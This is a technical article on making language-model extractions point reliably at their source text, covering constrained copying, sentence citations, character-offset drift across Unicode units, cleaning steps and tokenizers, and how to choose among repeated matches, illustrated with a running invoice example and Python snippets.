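The paper's headline claim that the three parts together reduce hallucinations "by up to 85%" comes from the last row. That figure is the best scorer's recall on items that already came with a span from the document. It doesn't measure how many bad quotes the aligner removes, and Barrow and colleagues didn't run the pipeline with one part missing to find out.

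It is still a good result for a cheap model. The 500 human labels took about two hours, and each check costs roughly a two-thousandth as much as using GPT-4.1 as a grader. But without that training the same model missed almost four in five unsafe items, so a developer can't expect 85% on a new kind of document without labelling some of it. The scorer also misses about one unsafe item in seven. o4-mini produced about one unsafe passage in every two decisions, so at that rate about one in 14 decisions would still contain an unsafe passage after filtering. Because the pipeline only filters, it can't recover a fact that the extractor overlooked.

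### Other measures of similarity

Other systems measure similarity differently but have the same trouble with small, important changes. *EvidenT* (2026) describes an assistant for company documents that counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, usually with n = 5. It keeps a quoted passage if a large enough share of the passage's n-grams also occur in the cited document. If none do, the model may have cited the wrong document, so the assistant looks for the right one.

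A passage of 30 words has 26 runs of five consecutive words. If the model changes one number in the middle, the five runs that include the number no longer match, but the other 21 (81%) still do. The share of matching runs measures how much of the passage the model copied, which helps spot invented paragraphs. It doesn't locate the passage, so a program still has to compute the offsets.

Developers sometimes want this tolerance. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tries to identify which sentences of a prompt a model used when it wrote a biography. Its matching deliberately accepts slips such as "1953" for "1954", where three of the four digits agree (a similarity of 0.75), because a slightly wrong year still helps identify the source sentence. But if the year is the value in the record, the same rule accepts the error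 that the check should catch.

### LogitMatch: a quote that can't differ from the text

LogitMatch, the method by Semin and colleagues mentioned earlier, prevents copying errors while the model is writing. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses these scores to choose the next token. LogitMatch rules out every token that would make the quote differ from the source text. It switches between three modes:

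- In default mode, the model writes as usual. This covers the JSON punctuation and the other fields.
- When the model reaches the value of the field that holds the quote, select mode begins. The model has to choose one token that occurs in the input.
- Copy mode follows at once. The model can either continue with the next piece of the input or write a closing quotation mark, which returns it to default mode.

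For the fee in the invoice, the model might choose "Fee" in select mode. In copy mode it can then write ":" or end the quote. If it continues to "Fee: €", the next characters can only be "500". It cannot write "450", change a capital letter or leave out a space.

A model doesn't always divide its output into tokens the way the tokenizer divided the input. If the input contains "Hello" as a single token, the model may write "Hel" and then "lo". LogitMatch therefore allows any token that matches the start of the remaining text, not just the next input token. A token can also combine a quotation mark with other characters, such as an opening mark with the word "London" or a closing mark with a comma. The program has to split such tokens and apply the copying rule only to the part inside the quotation marks.

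The gain from LogitMatch depends on how often the model miscopies. One input sentence had "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen. Llama 3.3 70B normally quoted it as "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search can't find, but with LogitMatch it kept the spaces. On the grammar texts, which have many such spaces, F1 rose from 12.1 to 17.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.5 to 23.0 for Mistral Small. On names, where ordinary matching already worked well, F1 fell slightly, from 74.1 to 73.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 81.7 to 79.8 for Llama.

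Both smaller models still did better on the grammar texts with tagging, at 27.2 and 31.3.

The restriction can hide an error. Without it, an invented quote would normally fail the search, and the program would notice. LogitMatch makes the model write a real passage instead, so the search succeeds even if the passage doesn't support the extracted value. Select mode also doesn't allow an empty quote, so a model that finds no evidence has to omit the whole entry. Developers who use this method therefore need a schema that allows omission and a separate check that each quote supports its value.

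LogitMatch needs access to the logits, so it works with models that developers run themselves. Semin and colleagues couldn't use it with GPT-5-mini, which doesn't expose its logits. LogitMatch also doesn't determine which of several identical passages the model was quoting.

### Citations: pointing at whole sentences

For its Claude models, Anthropic instead has software divide the document into units before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, as it stood in November 2026, the system splits plain text into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model writes its citations in an internal format, which software converts into the cited text and its location. For plain text, the location is a pair of character offsets, counted as in the invoice example.

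The model doesn't have to count characters, and the developer doesn't pay for the cited text as output tokens. Since the software fills in both the text and the offsets, they should always agree. A slice check on a citation therefore tests little more than whether the developer has kept the same source text.

The offsets cover the whole sentence that contains the value. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the model extracts the colours of the grass and the sky. The citation for "green" is [0,20), which covers the first sentence and the space after it. The word is at [13,18). A program can find it by searching for "green" within the cited sentence, which is much safer than searching the whole document.

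If the splitter treats each full stop in the invoice as the end of a sentence, the deposit's citation is [0,15) and the fee's is [15,25). These citations are good because each includes the label that identifies the amount. If the invoice read "Deposit €500, fee €500." instead, both values would be in one sentence and have the same citation.

For a PDF, Anthropic returns only page numbers, and it can't cite a scan without extractable text. Developers can split a document into their own blocks, and the citations then give block numbers. An accounts department could make each line of an invoice a block and record where each block starts.

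Anthropic warns that if a prompt asks for only a JSON object, the request succeeds but the answer may have few or no citations. It recommends asking for one line per field, in the form "field: value", and building the record from these lines in code. The code then has to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither.

The design prevents miscounted offsets and miscopied quotes, but the model can still cite an irrelevant sentence or cite nothing. Anthropic's guide gives no figures for how often either happens.

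There is some independent evidence that pointing at prepared units works better than copying. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting models to retrieve passages from guidelines for safety-critical use. Having the model choose source lines by number gave the best results with both large and small models, and every method they proposed beat a prompt that asked the model to copy the relevant text. Line numbers worked best for texts laid out like protocols, while other methods had advantages in wordier documents, where a line may be a poor unit of meaning.

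### Slovak court decisions: copy once, then use tags

The pipeline for Slovak court decisions, described earlier, combines copying with numbered units. After its alignment step, the invoice would look like this:

```
Deposit: €<span id="s1">500</span>. Fee: €<span id="s2">500</span>.
```

The model copies each passage only once, which avoids errors from repeated copying, and the tags keep the two amounts apart in all later steps. But if the first alignment puts "s2" around the wrong passage, every later step will use the wrong passage. Knap and colleagues also note that tags inside the text are awkward for passages that overlap or consist of separate pieces.

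They tested the pipeline on 200 descriptions of drunk driving and counted a span as correct if it overlapped the gold span by at least 50%. With their first set of instructions, 55.2% of spans were correct. After legal experts clarified the instructions, the same model got 63.9% correct. The figure was 98.5% for the date of the offence, which a judgment usually states outright, but only 34.5% for the status of the driver's licence, where the model may have to infer that the licence was valid because the judgment doesn't mention it.

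With the revised instructions, the model named the correct substance in 92.3% of cases, but its span matched the gold span in only 63.9%. Some of the mismatched spans may still be good evidence, because an overlap score counts only the passage that the annotators chose as correct. For example, one judgment describes a man who drove "after consuming alcoholic beverages" and later gives the alcohol level in his breath. Either passage would support the value "alcohol".

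## Why do correct offsets end up pointing at the wrong text?

A search gives the exact position of a quote, but only in the string it searched. If the next program has a slightly different copy of the document, or counts characters differently, the same start and end offsets select different text. This is called offset drift, and unlike a model's counting errors, it affects even offsets that a program computed correctly.

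### Four ways to count characters

Suppose the supplier's template puts a receipt emoji and a space before the invoice line:

```
🧾 Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.
```

The line is two characters longer than before, so the offsets for the fee's "500" should change from [21,24) to [23,26). They do in Python, but not in JavaScript.

Programs count text in different units. Unicode, the standard for the characters of the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point. Python counts code points, while JavaScript counts 16-bit units called UTF-16 units. Most characters take one UTF-16 unit, but some, including the receipt emoji, take two. Files and network requests usually hold text as UTF-8 bytes, where a plain English letter takes one byte, the euro sign three and the receipt emoji four. Some programs count visible characters, or graphemes, which can each consist of several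 code points.

| Unit | Span of the fee's "500" | Used by default in |
|---|---|---|
| Visible characters | [23,26) | Elixir's `String.slice` |
| Code points | [23,26) | Python |
| UTF-16 units | [24,27) | JavaScript, Java, .NET |
| UTF-8 bytes | [30,33) | Go, Rust |

If a JavaScript program stores [24,27), a Python program that uses those offsets gets "00." as the slice. The byte offsets [30,33) are past the end of the line, which has only 27 code points, so Python returns an empty string without an error. On the original line, code points and UTF-16 units give the same offsets because the euro sign counts as one in both, so a developer who tests only on invoices without emoji won't notice the mistake.

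LangExtract's Elixir port returns byte offsets, and its guide warns about a similar case. In "café au lait", the words "au lait" start at character 5 but byte 6, because "é" takes two bytes. Elixir's usual slicing function counts visible characters, so it returns "u lait" when given the byte offsets.

Visible characters are closest to what a reader would count, but Unicode's rules for them change. Microsoft's *Multilingual and emoji support in Language service features* gives the example of the Hindi word अनुच्छेद, which has eight code points (five letters and three combining marks). Microsoft's service follows Unicode 8.0.0 and counts five visible characters in this word. Unicode has since changed its rule for joined consonants, so a library that follows a recent version counts four.

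Extraction services use all of these units. Microsoft's returns visible characters by default, but a parameter called `stringIndexType` switches it to code points or UTF-16 units. Google Cloud's text-analysis service lets the caller choose UTF-8, UTF-16 or UTF-32 (which amounts to code points), and sets every offset to −1 if the caller doesn't choose. When Google's Gemini models link parts of an answer to sources, the positions of those parts are in bytes. Google Cloud's *Interface GroundingSupportSegment (1.10.0)* says so for the JavaScript library, and Firebase's *Segment* for Kotlin, although strings in both languages count UTF-16 units. (These positions refer to the answer, so they can't serve as offsets into the source text.)

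Amazon's documentation on offsets varies by service. *ICD10CMEntity*, which describes medical entities, specifies code points. *Entity*, for general text, names no unit and says that the end offset runs to "the last character", which leaves unclear whether the end is inclusive. *DocumentCharLocation*, for citations, says only "character position". Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a character in its citation offsets. A developer can find out by sending a document that starts with the receipt emoji and checking the returned offsets.

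The standard for annotating web pages once had the same gap. W3C's *(model) vague definition of charactor position for text position selector* (2016) pointed out that "character position" could mean several units and that programs with different assumptions wouldn't work together. Later that month, Sanderson (2016) added a rule that selections must count code points and shouldn't begin or end inside a visible character. Treora notes in a bug report for software that implements the standard that the published version kept this rule. But danielweck pointed out in *TextPositionSelector, thoughts about Unicode code point vs. UTF16 code unit* that the e-book format EPUB counts UTF-16 units, so a pointer made for one standard has to be converted before a program can use it with the other.

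The conversion is simple if the program still has the text:

```
offset in the new unit = length of the preceding text, measured in the new unit
```

In the line with the emoji, 23 code points come before the fee's "500". That text is 24 UTF-16 units or 30 bytes long, and these counts are the start offsets in the table. The program computes the end offset the same way.

### Edits that change the length of the text

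Most systems clean a document before they send it to a model. Every character the cleaning adds or removes shifts all the text after it.

Unicode normalisation can shift offsets without changing how the text looks, so it is easy to overlook. Unicode can represent "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by a combining accent. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents a function, NFD, that splits such letters, and another form, NFC, joins them again. In "Café Zoé. Deposit: €500.", "500" is at [20,23) with joined letters and at [22,25) with split letters, because each split "é" adds one code point. If a program applies the second span to the joined text, it gets "0." instead of "500".

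Python's built-in normalisation function returns the new text without a record of what moved. In *Get changed offsets of unicode normalization?*, Johann asked Python's developers for a version that also reports the changed offsets. One reply suggested normalising only the text before an offset and measuring its length, but Johann objected that this repeats almost the same work for every offset. Another reply suggested comparing the two texts with Python's `difflib`, which may merge several small changes into one large replacement and lose the exact position inside it.

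A byte-order mark is an invisible character that some programs write at the start of a file. If the extraction program removes it but the display program doesn't, every offset is one too low for the displayed text. The deposit's offsets, [10,13), then select "€50".

Windows programs usually end a line with two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while other systems use only the line feed. If the deposit and the fee are on separate lines, the fee's "500" is at [22,25) with Windows line endings and at [21,24) without the carriage return. The offset shifts by one more character with each line, so on the last line of a 60-line invoice the shift is 59.

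For *Dataset from a human-in-the-loop approach to identify functionally important protein residues*, Vollmar, Tirunagari and colleagues (2024) marked terms in research articles on protein structure by character position. Some of the files had extra line breaks inside paragraphs, often in captions, which shifted the paragraph's offset by one and misplaced its annotations. The breaks probably came from the conversion of publishers' files into a common format. Vollmar and colleagues fixed what they could and lost about 21 annotations per batch of ten articles, or 0.2%. They found the problem only because they were converting the annotations to another format.

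HTML adds larger shifts. A web page can write the euro sign as `&euro;`, which is six characters long until a program decodes it. The source of the invoice might then be:

```
Deposit: &euro;500. Fee: &euro;500.
```

Here the deposit's "500" is at [15,18) and the fee's is at [31,34). In the decoded line, [15,18) is the word "Fee", and [31,34) doesn't exist. *Establishing a New State-of-the-Art for French Named Entity Recognition* (2020) describes a project to transfer name annotations from raw text to a tokenized copy of the same corpus. Undecoded "&" signs were one of the main causes of failed matches, and the paper also lists small changes to the text, such as a missing comma. The project logged every failure and corrected the texts by hand.

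Programs that remove personal data can shift text further. In a dataset of Arabic propaganda, someone had replaced the user names in tweets with "@USER" but left the annotations unchanged. Replacing "@HadiPresident", for example, shortens the text by nine characters. Abir and Oflazer (2024), in *Nullpointer at ArAIEval Shared Task*, found one annotation that ran from 78 to 88 in a text of 69 characters, possibly for this reason. In such cases, they searched for the annotated text instead of using the stored offsets. The search failed for some annotations because invisible control characters for right-to-left writing had reversed the parentheses, so they corrected those by hand.

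In their own cleaning step, Abir and Oflazer replaced each unwanted character with a space instead of deleting it, so that later positions stayed the same. This preserves offsets in only one unit. If a Python program replaces the receipt emoji with one space, later code-point offsets don't change, but later UTF-16 offsets fall by one and later byte offsets by three.

### Text from PDFs and scans

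A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, and it may not contain one continuous string that an offset could index into. An extraction program therefore has to determine the reading order, spaces and line breaks, so two programs, or two versions of one program, can produce different strings from the same file. PDFs also often contain "ﬁ" as one joined character, which some forms of normalisation turn into two letters.

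Words broken across lines cause similar trouble. If the invoice is too narrow for its first word, the extracted text might begin like this:

```
De-
posit: €500.
```

The hyphen and the line break shift the "500" to [12,15). When a program removes them to rejoin the word, the "500" moves back to [10,13).

*Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (2026) describes a pipeline that stores a page number and two character offsets for each piece of extracted text. Its cleaning step removes repeated headers and footers, repairs hyphenated words and standardises spaces, but must keep the offsets valid. To do this, it has to record every character it removes, because an offset into the cleaned page no longer matches the page as first extracted.

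When a document exists both on paper and as electronic text, a program can also align the two afterwards. *Word-Level Alignment of Paper Documents with their Electronic Full-Text Counterparts* (2021) does this word by word with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which finds the best pairing of two sequences and allows gaps. It treats the electronic text as correct and changes only the words from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from an image. For instance, it may join the start of a word, a hyphen and the rest of the word into one. The memory needed grows with the product of the lengths of the two texts, so the program first merges matching stretches.

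### Positions reported by tokenizers

Some extraction models label tokens instead of writing quotes, so a program has to convert the labelled tokens into character offsets. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains that the company's "fast" tokenizers record which stretch of the original text each token came from. This record, called the offset mapping, is convenient but has had bugs.

Lightrun's *Fast tokenizers calculate wrong offsets when special characters are present* reproduces the output from a bug report in which a tokenizer for the language model BERT was given the sentence "A, naïve [MASK] AllenNLP sentence." The slices are correct up to and including "naïve", but the next two are " [MASK" and " Alle", and the last is "e" instead of the full stop. Every offset after "naïve" is one too low, which would happen if the tokenizer had miscounted the "ï". Debian's *CHANGELOG.md*,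 a copy of the tokenizer library's version history, lists two more fixes for offsets that came from a normalisation step.

A bug in the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models made it return empty spans. In *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, Aflt98 ran the tokenizer on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and got pairs such as (3,3), (9,9) and (15,15). Most of these numbers are plausible start positions, but each end equals its start, so every slice is empty. In *BUGs on offset-mapping*, another user got correct spans for the first two pieces of text and empty ones after that. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, replaced the offset calculation in its own code and described the original as buggy. An empty slice can pass a careless check because a substring search finds the empty string in every text.

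A third report, *Issues with offset_mapping values*, concerns input that the user had already split into words. From the second word on, the first piece of each word had the offsets (1,1) instead of (0,1), and a reply confirmed that this was a bug.

Even without bugs, tokenizers handle spaces differently. Many attach the space before a word to the word itself. In *Offset mappings differ for tokenizers*, the GPT-2 tokenizer returns " is" and " a" with the spaces included, while the DeBERTa tokenizer returns " is" but separates the next space from "a". *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping* reports the same problem with a Qwen3 model. For the fee in the original invoice, such tokens would give [14,24), or " Fee: €500". The quote "Fee: €500" is at [15,24), so the extra space makes the slice check fail. Some tokenizers have a setting, `trim_offsets`, that leaves such spaces out of the offsets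 when turned on, according to the documentation quoted in *What does "trim_offsets" do in tokenizer post-processor?*.

A token can also end in the middle of a character. Some tokenizers build tokens from bytes, so the three bytes of a euro sign may be split between two tokens. A span that begins with the second token starts inside the sign, so its bytes don't form a valid string. The *Normalization and Offsets Contract* for KeemenaSubwords, a Julia tokenizer library, treats this as expected behaviour. The library's slicing function returns nothing for such a span, and a second function returns the raw bytes. The library also counts from 1, as Julia does, so the deposit's "500" in the original invoice is at [13,16) instead of [12,15), its position in bytes counted from 0.

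Finally, the boundaries of a value may not match those of any token. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "€500" as one token, and the extracted value is "500" at [10,13). spaCy's *Doc*, which documents a widely used language-processing library, offers three settings for converting such a span with its function `char_span`:

- `strict`, the default, returns `None` because the span starts inside a token.
- `contract` keeps only the tokens that lie completely inside the span, and here there are none.
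- `expand` takes every token that the span touches, so the result is "€500".

With a language model's output, the choice of alignment mode can change the value. In an example from *Have trouble to understand alignment_mode arguments*, `contract` reduces "New Y" to "New". In *Disappearing spans when using data-to-spacy*, a user had lost annotations during a conversion. A reply suggested `expand`, which turned a two-character span into "Dr.", but warned that this setting may also mark unintended text. A safer first step is the short script in *Anotation task format for ner_manual interface*, which runs `char_span` with the strict setting on every example and prints those that return `None` so that a person can correct them.

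Token positions are a poor choice for permanent storage because a new tokenizer version can change them all. *Thirty Musts for Meaning Banking* (2020) tells people who annotate large text collections never to annotate tokenized text and to use character offsets into the raw text instead. Tokenizers make mistakes, and a later correction would break every annotation that refers to token numbers.

### Offsets inside chunks

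A long document may not fit into one request, so the program cuts it into chunks. Any position found in a chunk counts from the start of that chunk. To get the position in the document, the program adds the chunk's own start:

```
offset in document = start of chunk + offset in chunk
```

If a program cuts the invoice after its first sentence and the space that follows, the second chunk is "Fee: €500." and starts at 15. The fee's "500" is at [6,9) in the chunk, so the program must add 15 to get its position in the document, [21,24). Without that addition, the span points to [6,9) of the whole line, which is "t: ". If the start is added twice, perhaps because a library has already added it, the span becomes [36,39), which is out of range here but would point to other text in a longer document. The LangExtract port adds the start before it returns a span, so adding it again in the calling code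 would cause this second error.

Chunks often overlap so that no sentence gets cut in half, which means a program can't find a chunk's start by adding up the lengths of the earlier chunks. If chunks are 1,000 characters long and overlap by 100, the second chunk starts at 900 and the third at 1,800, but adding the lengths gives 1,000 and 2,000. The error grows by 100 characters with every chunk.

The overlap also means two chunks can contain the same value. If the second chunk of the invoice started at 9, it would include the deposit's "500" at [1,4), and the first chunk has it at [10,13). Once the program adds each chunk's start to its offsets, both are [10,13), and it can remove the duplicate. The multi-document summarisation system in *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) follows this order. It cuts long documents into overlapping chunks, finds each quote with a search, and restores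 the document-wide offsets before it merges the results.

langextract-rust's *Cross-Referenced Assessment & Remaining Work Plan* (2026) lists several chunking errors that the developers of this Rust version of LangExtract found when they reviewed their code in early 2026. The program located each chunk by searching for its text in the document, and if the search failed, it used a fallback position without warning. Such a search can also return the wrong place when a page footer or a standard clause appears more than once. Merging small chunks into larger ones also corrupted the offsets. The corrected code keeps a running position, logs a warning if the text there doesn't match, and takes each merged chunk directly from the source text instead of joining the pieces.

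### Finding the cause of a shift

The size of an offset error often reveals its cause. To measure it, a developer can search for several quotes that occur only once in the document and subtract each true start from the stated one. In the line with the emoji, UTF-16 offsets read as code points are one too high for both amounts, because the emoji comes before both and is the only character that UTF-16 counts as two. Byte offsets are five too high for the deposit and seven too high for the fee, because another euro sign comes between them.

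| Size of the error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same everywhere | A byte-order mark, a removed heading, or counting from 1 |
| The same within a chunk, different between chunks | A missing or wrong chunk start |
| One more on each line | Converted line endings |
| Larger after each accented letter, euro sign or emoji | A different unit or Unicode form |
| Larger by 4 or 5 after each "&" or "€" | Decoded HTML entities |

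A program can detect an offset beyond the end of the text. It can also detect Google Cloud's −1 and spaCy's `None`, because neither is a valid start offset. But the program has to test for these values. Python treats −1 as the index of the last character and returns an empty string for a slice beyond the end of the text. Java raises an error in both cases.

Wrong offsets that stay inside the text are harder to notice. "00." is obviously not the fee, but a shift in a table of prices can easily land on another price. The slice check catches this if the other price's text is different, but not if it is the same. For example, in the original invoice, a shift of 11 would move the deposit's offsets exactly onto the fee's "500".

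### Preventing drift

A developer can prevent most of these errors by fixing one version of the text and keeping a record of every change made from it:

1. Extract the text from the file once, save it, and stop changing it. Store a hash with it, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. The hash has to cover the extracted text, because the same PDF can give different text after a software update.
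2. Write down the unit, whether counting starts at 0, whether the end is exclusive, and which Unicode form the text is in.
3. Keep an offset map for every later edit that changes the text's length.
4. Convert all offsets back to the saved text before storing them.
5. Run the slice check after each conversion, and again in the program that displays the result.

geoextent's *Highlighting matches from the text/NER source* shows what the first two steps can look like. This tool finds places and dates in text. It removes any byte-order mark, converts the text to NFC, and only then computes offsets. The output includes the converted text along with fields that name the unit and the Unicode form, and the tool guarantees that each slice equals the extracted name. Users can leave the text out of the output to save space or protect private data. They then have to apply the same conversion to their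 own copy, or the offsets may not fit it.

Checking the hash before using an offset catches every change to the text, including changes the slice check would miss. But it can't show what changed or repair the offset.

For the third step, the program builds the map while it edits. Suppose the saved invoice has two spaces between its sentences:

```
source text:   Deposit: €500.  Fee: €500.
cleaned text:  Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.
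```

This Python function collapses repeated spaces and records where each remaining character came from:

```python
def collapse_spaces(source):
    cleaned, M = [], []
    for i, char in enumerate(source):
        if char == " " and cleaned and cleaned[-1] == " ":
            continue                  # drop the extra space
        cleaned.append(char)
        M.append(i)                   # position in the source text
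    return "".join(cleaned), M
```

Up to the first space between the sentences, at position 14, nothing moves, so M[14] = 14. After that each character was one position further along in the source text, so M[15] = 16, M[21] = 22 and M[23] = 24. A span [a,b) in the cleaned text then becomes

```
[ M[a], M[b−1] + 1 )
```

in the source text. The fee's "500" is at [21,24) in the cleaned text, and the formula gives [M[21], M[23] + 1) = [22,25). The slice of the source text there is "500". Without the conversion, [21,24) would select "€50".

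The formula uses the last character inside the span, at b−1, because M[b] can be wrong or missing. For the span [0,15), which covers the first sentence and the space after it, using M[15] would also include the deleted space. For a span that runs to the end of the text, M[b] doesn't exist.

Decoded HTML entities need a second list, because one character in the cleaned text can stand for several in the source. If E[j] is the end offset of the source text that became character j, the converted span is [M[a], E[b−1]). The first `&euro;` in the HTML version of the invoice covers [9,15), and this formula maps the decoded euro sign at [9,10) back to the whole entity. The first formula would return only "&". The slice check also has to decode the source slice before comparing the two strings.

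If the text is edited twice, the program can combine the maps by looking up each result of the later map in the earlier one. Chunk offsets can be converted too, but the program must add the chunk's start before applying the map. In the cleaned invoice, the chunk "Fee: €500." starts at 15 and has the amount at [6,9). Adding 15 gives [21,24), which the map converts to [22,25). Applying the map first and then adding 15 would give [21,24) in the source text, which is "€50" again. If the program checks the slice after each step, the first failed check shows which conversion went wrong.

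Several libraries build maps from normalised text back to the original. TensorFlow's *text.normalize_utf8_with_offsets_map* returns the normalised text with a map, which *text.find_source_offsets* uses to convert positions back. In TensorFlow's example, positions 0, 1 and 2 in a normalised company name become 0, 3 and 6 because each wide letter in the original took three bytes. Apache OpenNLP's *Interface OffsetMappingNameFinder* describes a similar feature for name recognition, with one function for spans in the normalised text and another for spans in the original input. The biomedical tool *LeadMine* keeps an index map when it changes "œ" to "oe" or removes the tags from "H<sub>2</sub>O".

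Without a map, a program has to compare the two texts to work out what changed. *iTextMine*, which combines the results of several text-mining tools for biology, does this because the tools' developers may not all preserve the original offsets. Some of the tools insert spaces before punctuation marks or write "alpha" for "α". An alignment algorithm finds the best match between the changed text and the original and moves each offset accordingly. This takes time proportional to the product of the two texts' lengths, whereas a map needs only a lookup. If the changed text is also gone and only the extracted strings remain, the program has to search for each one again, as Abir and Oflazer did. For the invoice, that search finds "500" twice, with no way to determine which one the lost offset pointed to.

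## Which occurrence does a repeated string refer to?

In the invoice `Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.`, the string "500" is the correct value for both the deposit, at [10,13), and the fee, at [21,24). If the model returns only the string, its position is ambiguous even when the text never changes. Choosing the right occurrence requires something more, such as a rule about order, a number from the model or a longer quote.

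### Matches inside longer numbers

Some candidates are accidents, and a program can remove them first. Suppose the deposit were €1500:

```
Deposit: €1500. Fee: €500.
```

The fee's amount is now at [22,25), but Python's `find("500")` returns 11, inside the deposit. The slice [11,14) is "500", so this wrong pointer passes the slice check. Short values cause the most trouble. A quantity of "5" would match inside both amounts, and the name "Ann" would match inside "Annual".

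The obvious remedy is to reject a match with a digit directly before or after it. This removes the "500" in "1500" but not the one in "1,500", where the neighbour is a comma. Matching whole tokens has the same gap. Since version 0.8.0, LangExtract's Elixir port has split numbers at their separators, as Google's code does, so "1,500" becomes "1", "," and "500", and an extracted "500" can match the last part. A stricter pattern handles both cases:

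```python
r"(?<![\d.,])500(?![.,]?\d)"
```

The pattern rejects "500" if it comes right after a digit, full stop or comma, or if a digit follows it, with or without a separator. Both amounts in the original invoice still match, because no digit follows their full stops. But the pattern also rejects the "500" in "500.00", so it misses that amount if the model leaves out the cents. It also accepts the "500" in "1 500", which is how many French invoices write the number, so the pattern has to fit the number format of the documents.

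### The first occurrence, or the next one in order

A simple rule is to take the first occurrence. For the invoice, this rule gives both fields the span [10,13), which is right for the deposit and wrong for the fee.

The Elixir port used this rule until version 0.5.0. According to LangExtract's changelog, 32% of the exactly matched spans in a named-entity benchmark landed on a position that another extraction had already taken. This may do little harm for names, since every "Ahab" in a chapter probably refers to the same man, but two equal amounts on an invoice are different facts.

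LangExtract now assigns occurrences to the whole list of extractions together. It goes through them in the order in which the model wrote them and gives each at most one exact match. A later extraction must get a later span, and spans can't overlap. Among the choices that meet these conditions, the program takes the one with the most matched tokens, and in a tie the one that ends earliest in the text. If the model writes the deposit first and then the fee, these are some of the choices:

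| Deposit | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [10,13) | [21,24) | allowed, 2 tokens matched |
| [21,24) | [10,13) | not allowed, wrong order |
| [10,13) | [10,13) | not allowed, same text twice |
| [10,13) | none | allowed, 1 token matched |

The first choice wins, and it is correct. But the rule knows nothing about deposits or fees, only that one "500" came before the other in the model's output. If the schema lists the fee first, the same rule produces this record:

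```json
{
  "fee":     {"value": "500", "start": 10, "end": 13},
  "deposit": {"value": "500", "start": 21, "end": 24}
}
```

These are the swapped pointers described earlier, which pass the slice check although each points to the other field's evidence. This time the program swapped them, and the model made no mistake. It filled in the fields in schema order, as models usually do. Reordering the schema would fix this invoice, but another supplier may print the fee first.

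The rule suits tasks where the model lists whatever it finds as it reads. The sample prompt from Goel and Kiraly asks for characters, emotions and relationships "in order of appearance", and LangExtract's README says the developer's examples should follow the same order. By default, the library warns about examples that don't. The rule is harder to apply to a record with fixed fields.

The rule can also fail when the order is right. If the schema asks only for the fee, the model returns a single "500". Both occurrences match one token, so the tie goes to the earlier one, the deposit. The rule works only if the model also extracts the earlier occurrences. If the model instead returns "500" three times, the first pass leaves one extraction unplaced. The port then searches for it separately and takes the first occurrence, [10,13).

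Other extractions can help. If the model also extracts the word "Fee" and lists it before the amount, both strings can be placed only if the amount is at [21,24). If the model quotes "Fee: €500" and "Deposit: €500" in the wrong order, the first pass can place only one of them, but the separate search then finds the other, which occurs only once.

After the port adopted the rule, its offsets for repeated mentions matched those of Google's library 90.9% of the time, about as often as for unique mentions. The comparison covers only mentions that both programs found the same number of times. This agreement shows that the port copies Google's behaviour well, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because two programs with the same rule make the same mistakes.

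The assignment runs separately in each chunk. If a program cuts the invoice after its first sentence, each chunk contains only one "500", so there is only one possible match. Smaller chunks therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but they may separate an amount from the heading that explains it.

### An occurrence number from the model

The model has read the text and may know which "500" it means, so a developer can ask it. The record for the fee then needs one more field:

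```json
{"text": "500", "label": "FEE", "occurrence": 2}
```

A program counts through the matches until it reaches the second:

```python
def nth_occurrence(source, quote, n):
    start = -1
    for _ in range(n):
        start = source.find(quote, start + 1)
        if start == -1:
            return None
    return start, start + len(quote)
```

For the invoice, `nth_occurrence(source, "500", 2)` returns (21, 24). The model and the program must count the same way. Semin and colleagues number occurrences from 1, but some of the earlier formats they survey start at 0. In the line with the deposit of €1500, a model would probably number the fee as the first "500", but this function counts it as the second because it also matches the "500" in "1500".

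Semin and colleagues tested the idea, which they credit to Klesnilová, on an artificial task they call conditional pattern lookup. They generated 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words and asked models to find all phrases that match a pattern and meet a condition. One instruction is to find every word followed by "dry", except where "house" comes before it. If the text contains "house very dry" and later "lamp very dry", only the second "very dry" counts. If a model returns only the phrase, its answer doesn't show which occurrence it selected, even if it selected the right one. The task is useful only for comparing the methods, since an ordinary pattern search would solve it easily.

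The table shows F1 in percent, calculated as before.

| Model | Matching | Matching with occurrence number | Tagging | Indexing with positions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 70.1 | 40.2 | 45.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43.8 | 69.1 | 53.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.5 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.4 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 83.2 |

Semin and colleagues report that including the occurrence number raised scores by about 30 to 50 percentage points. The four models in the table gained between 25 and 38 points. Gemma 4 31B gained more, scoring 94.7 with the number and 39.4 without it, though the run without it also enforced a JSON schema.

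Without an occurrence number, the larger models do hardly better than the small ones, which suggests that the output format limits them. The results with reasoning also suggest this. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 42.8 to 51.7 for plain matching, but from 40.2 to 89.4 for tagging. Matching with an occurrence number reached just 75.4, while indexing with positions in the text reached 93.5. Copying a position from the text was apparently easier for the model than counting occurrences.

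The occurrence number helps only a little on ordinary text. For names, it changed GPT-5-mini's score from 79.0 to 79.5 and Qwen3-8B's from 74.1 to 73.0. For grammatical errors, it added about 3 points for Qwen3-8B and Mistral and about 4 for GPT-5-mini. The gain may be larger for errors because they are so short, and short strings probably repeat more often.

The random texts average 537 characters. Finding the second of three matches in a text that short is much easier than finding the nineteenth "500" in a long price list. These experiments don't test how quickly counting becomes less accurate as documents get longer.

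### Longer quotes and stored context

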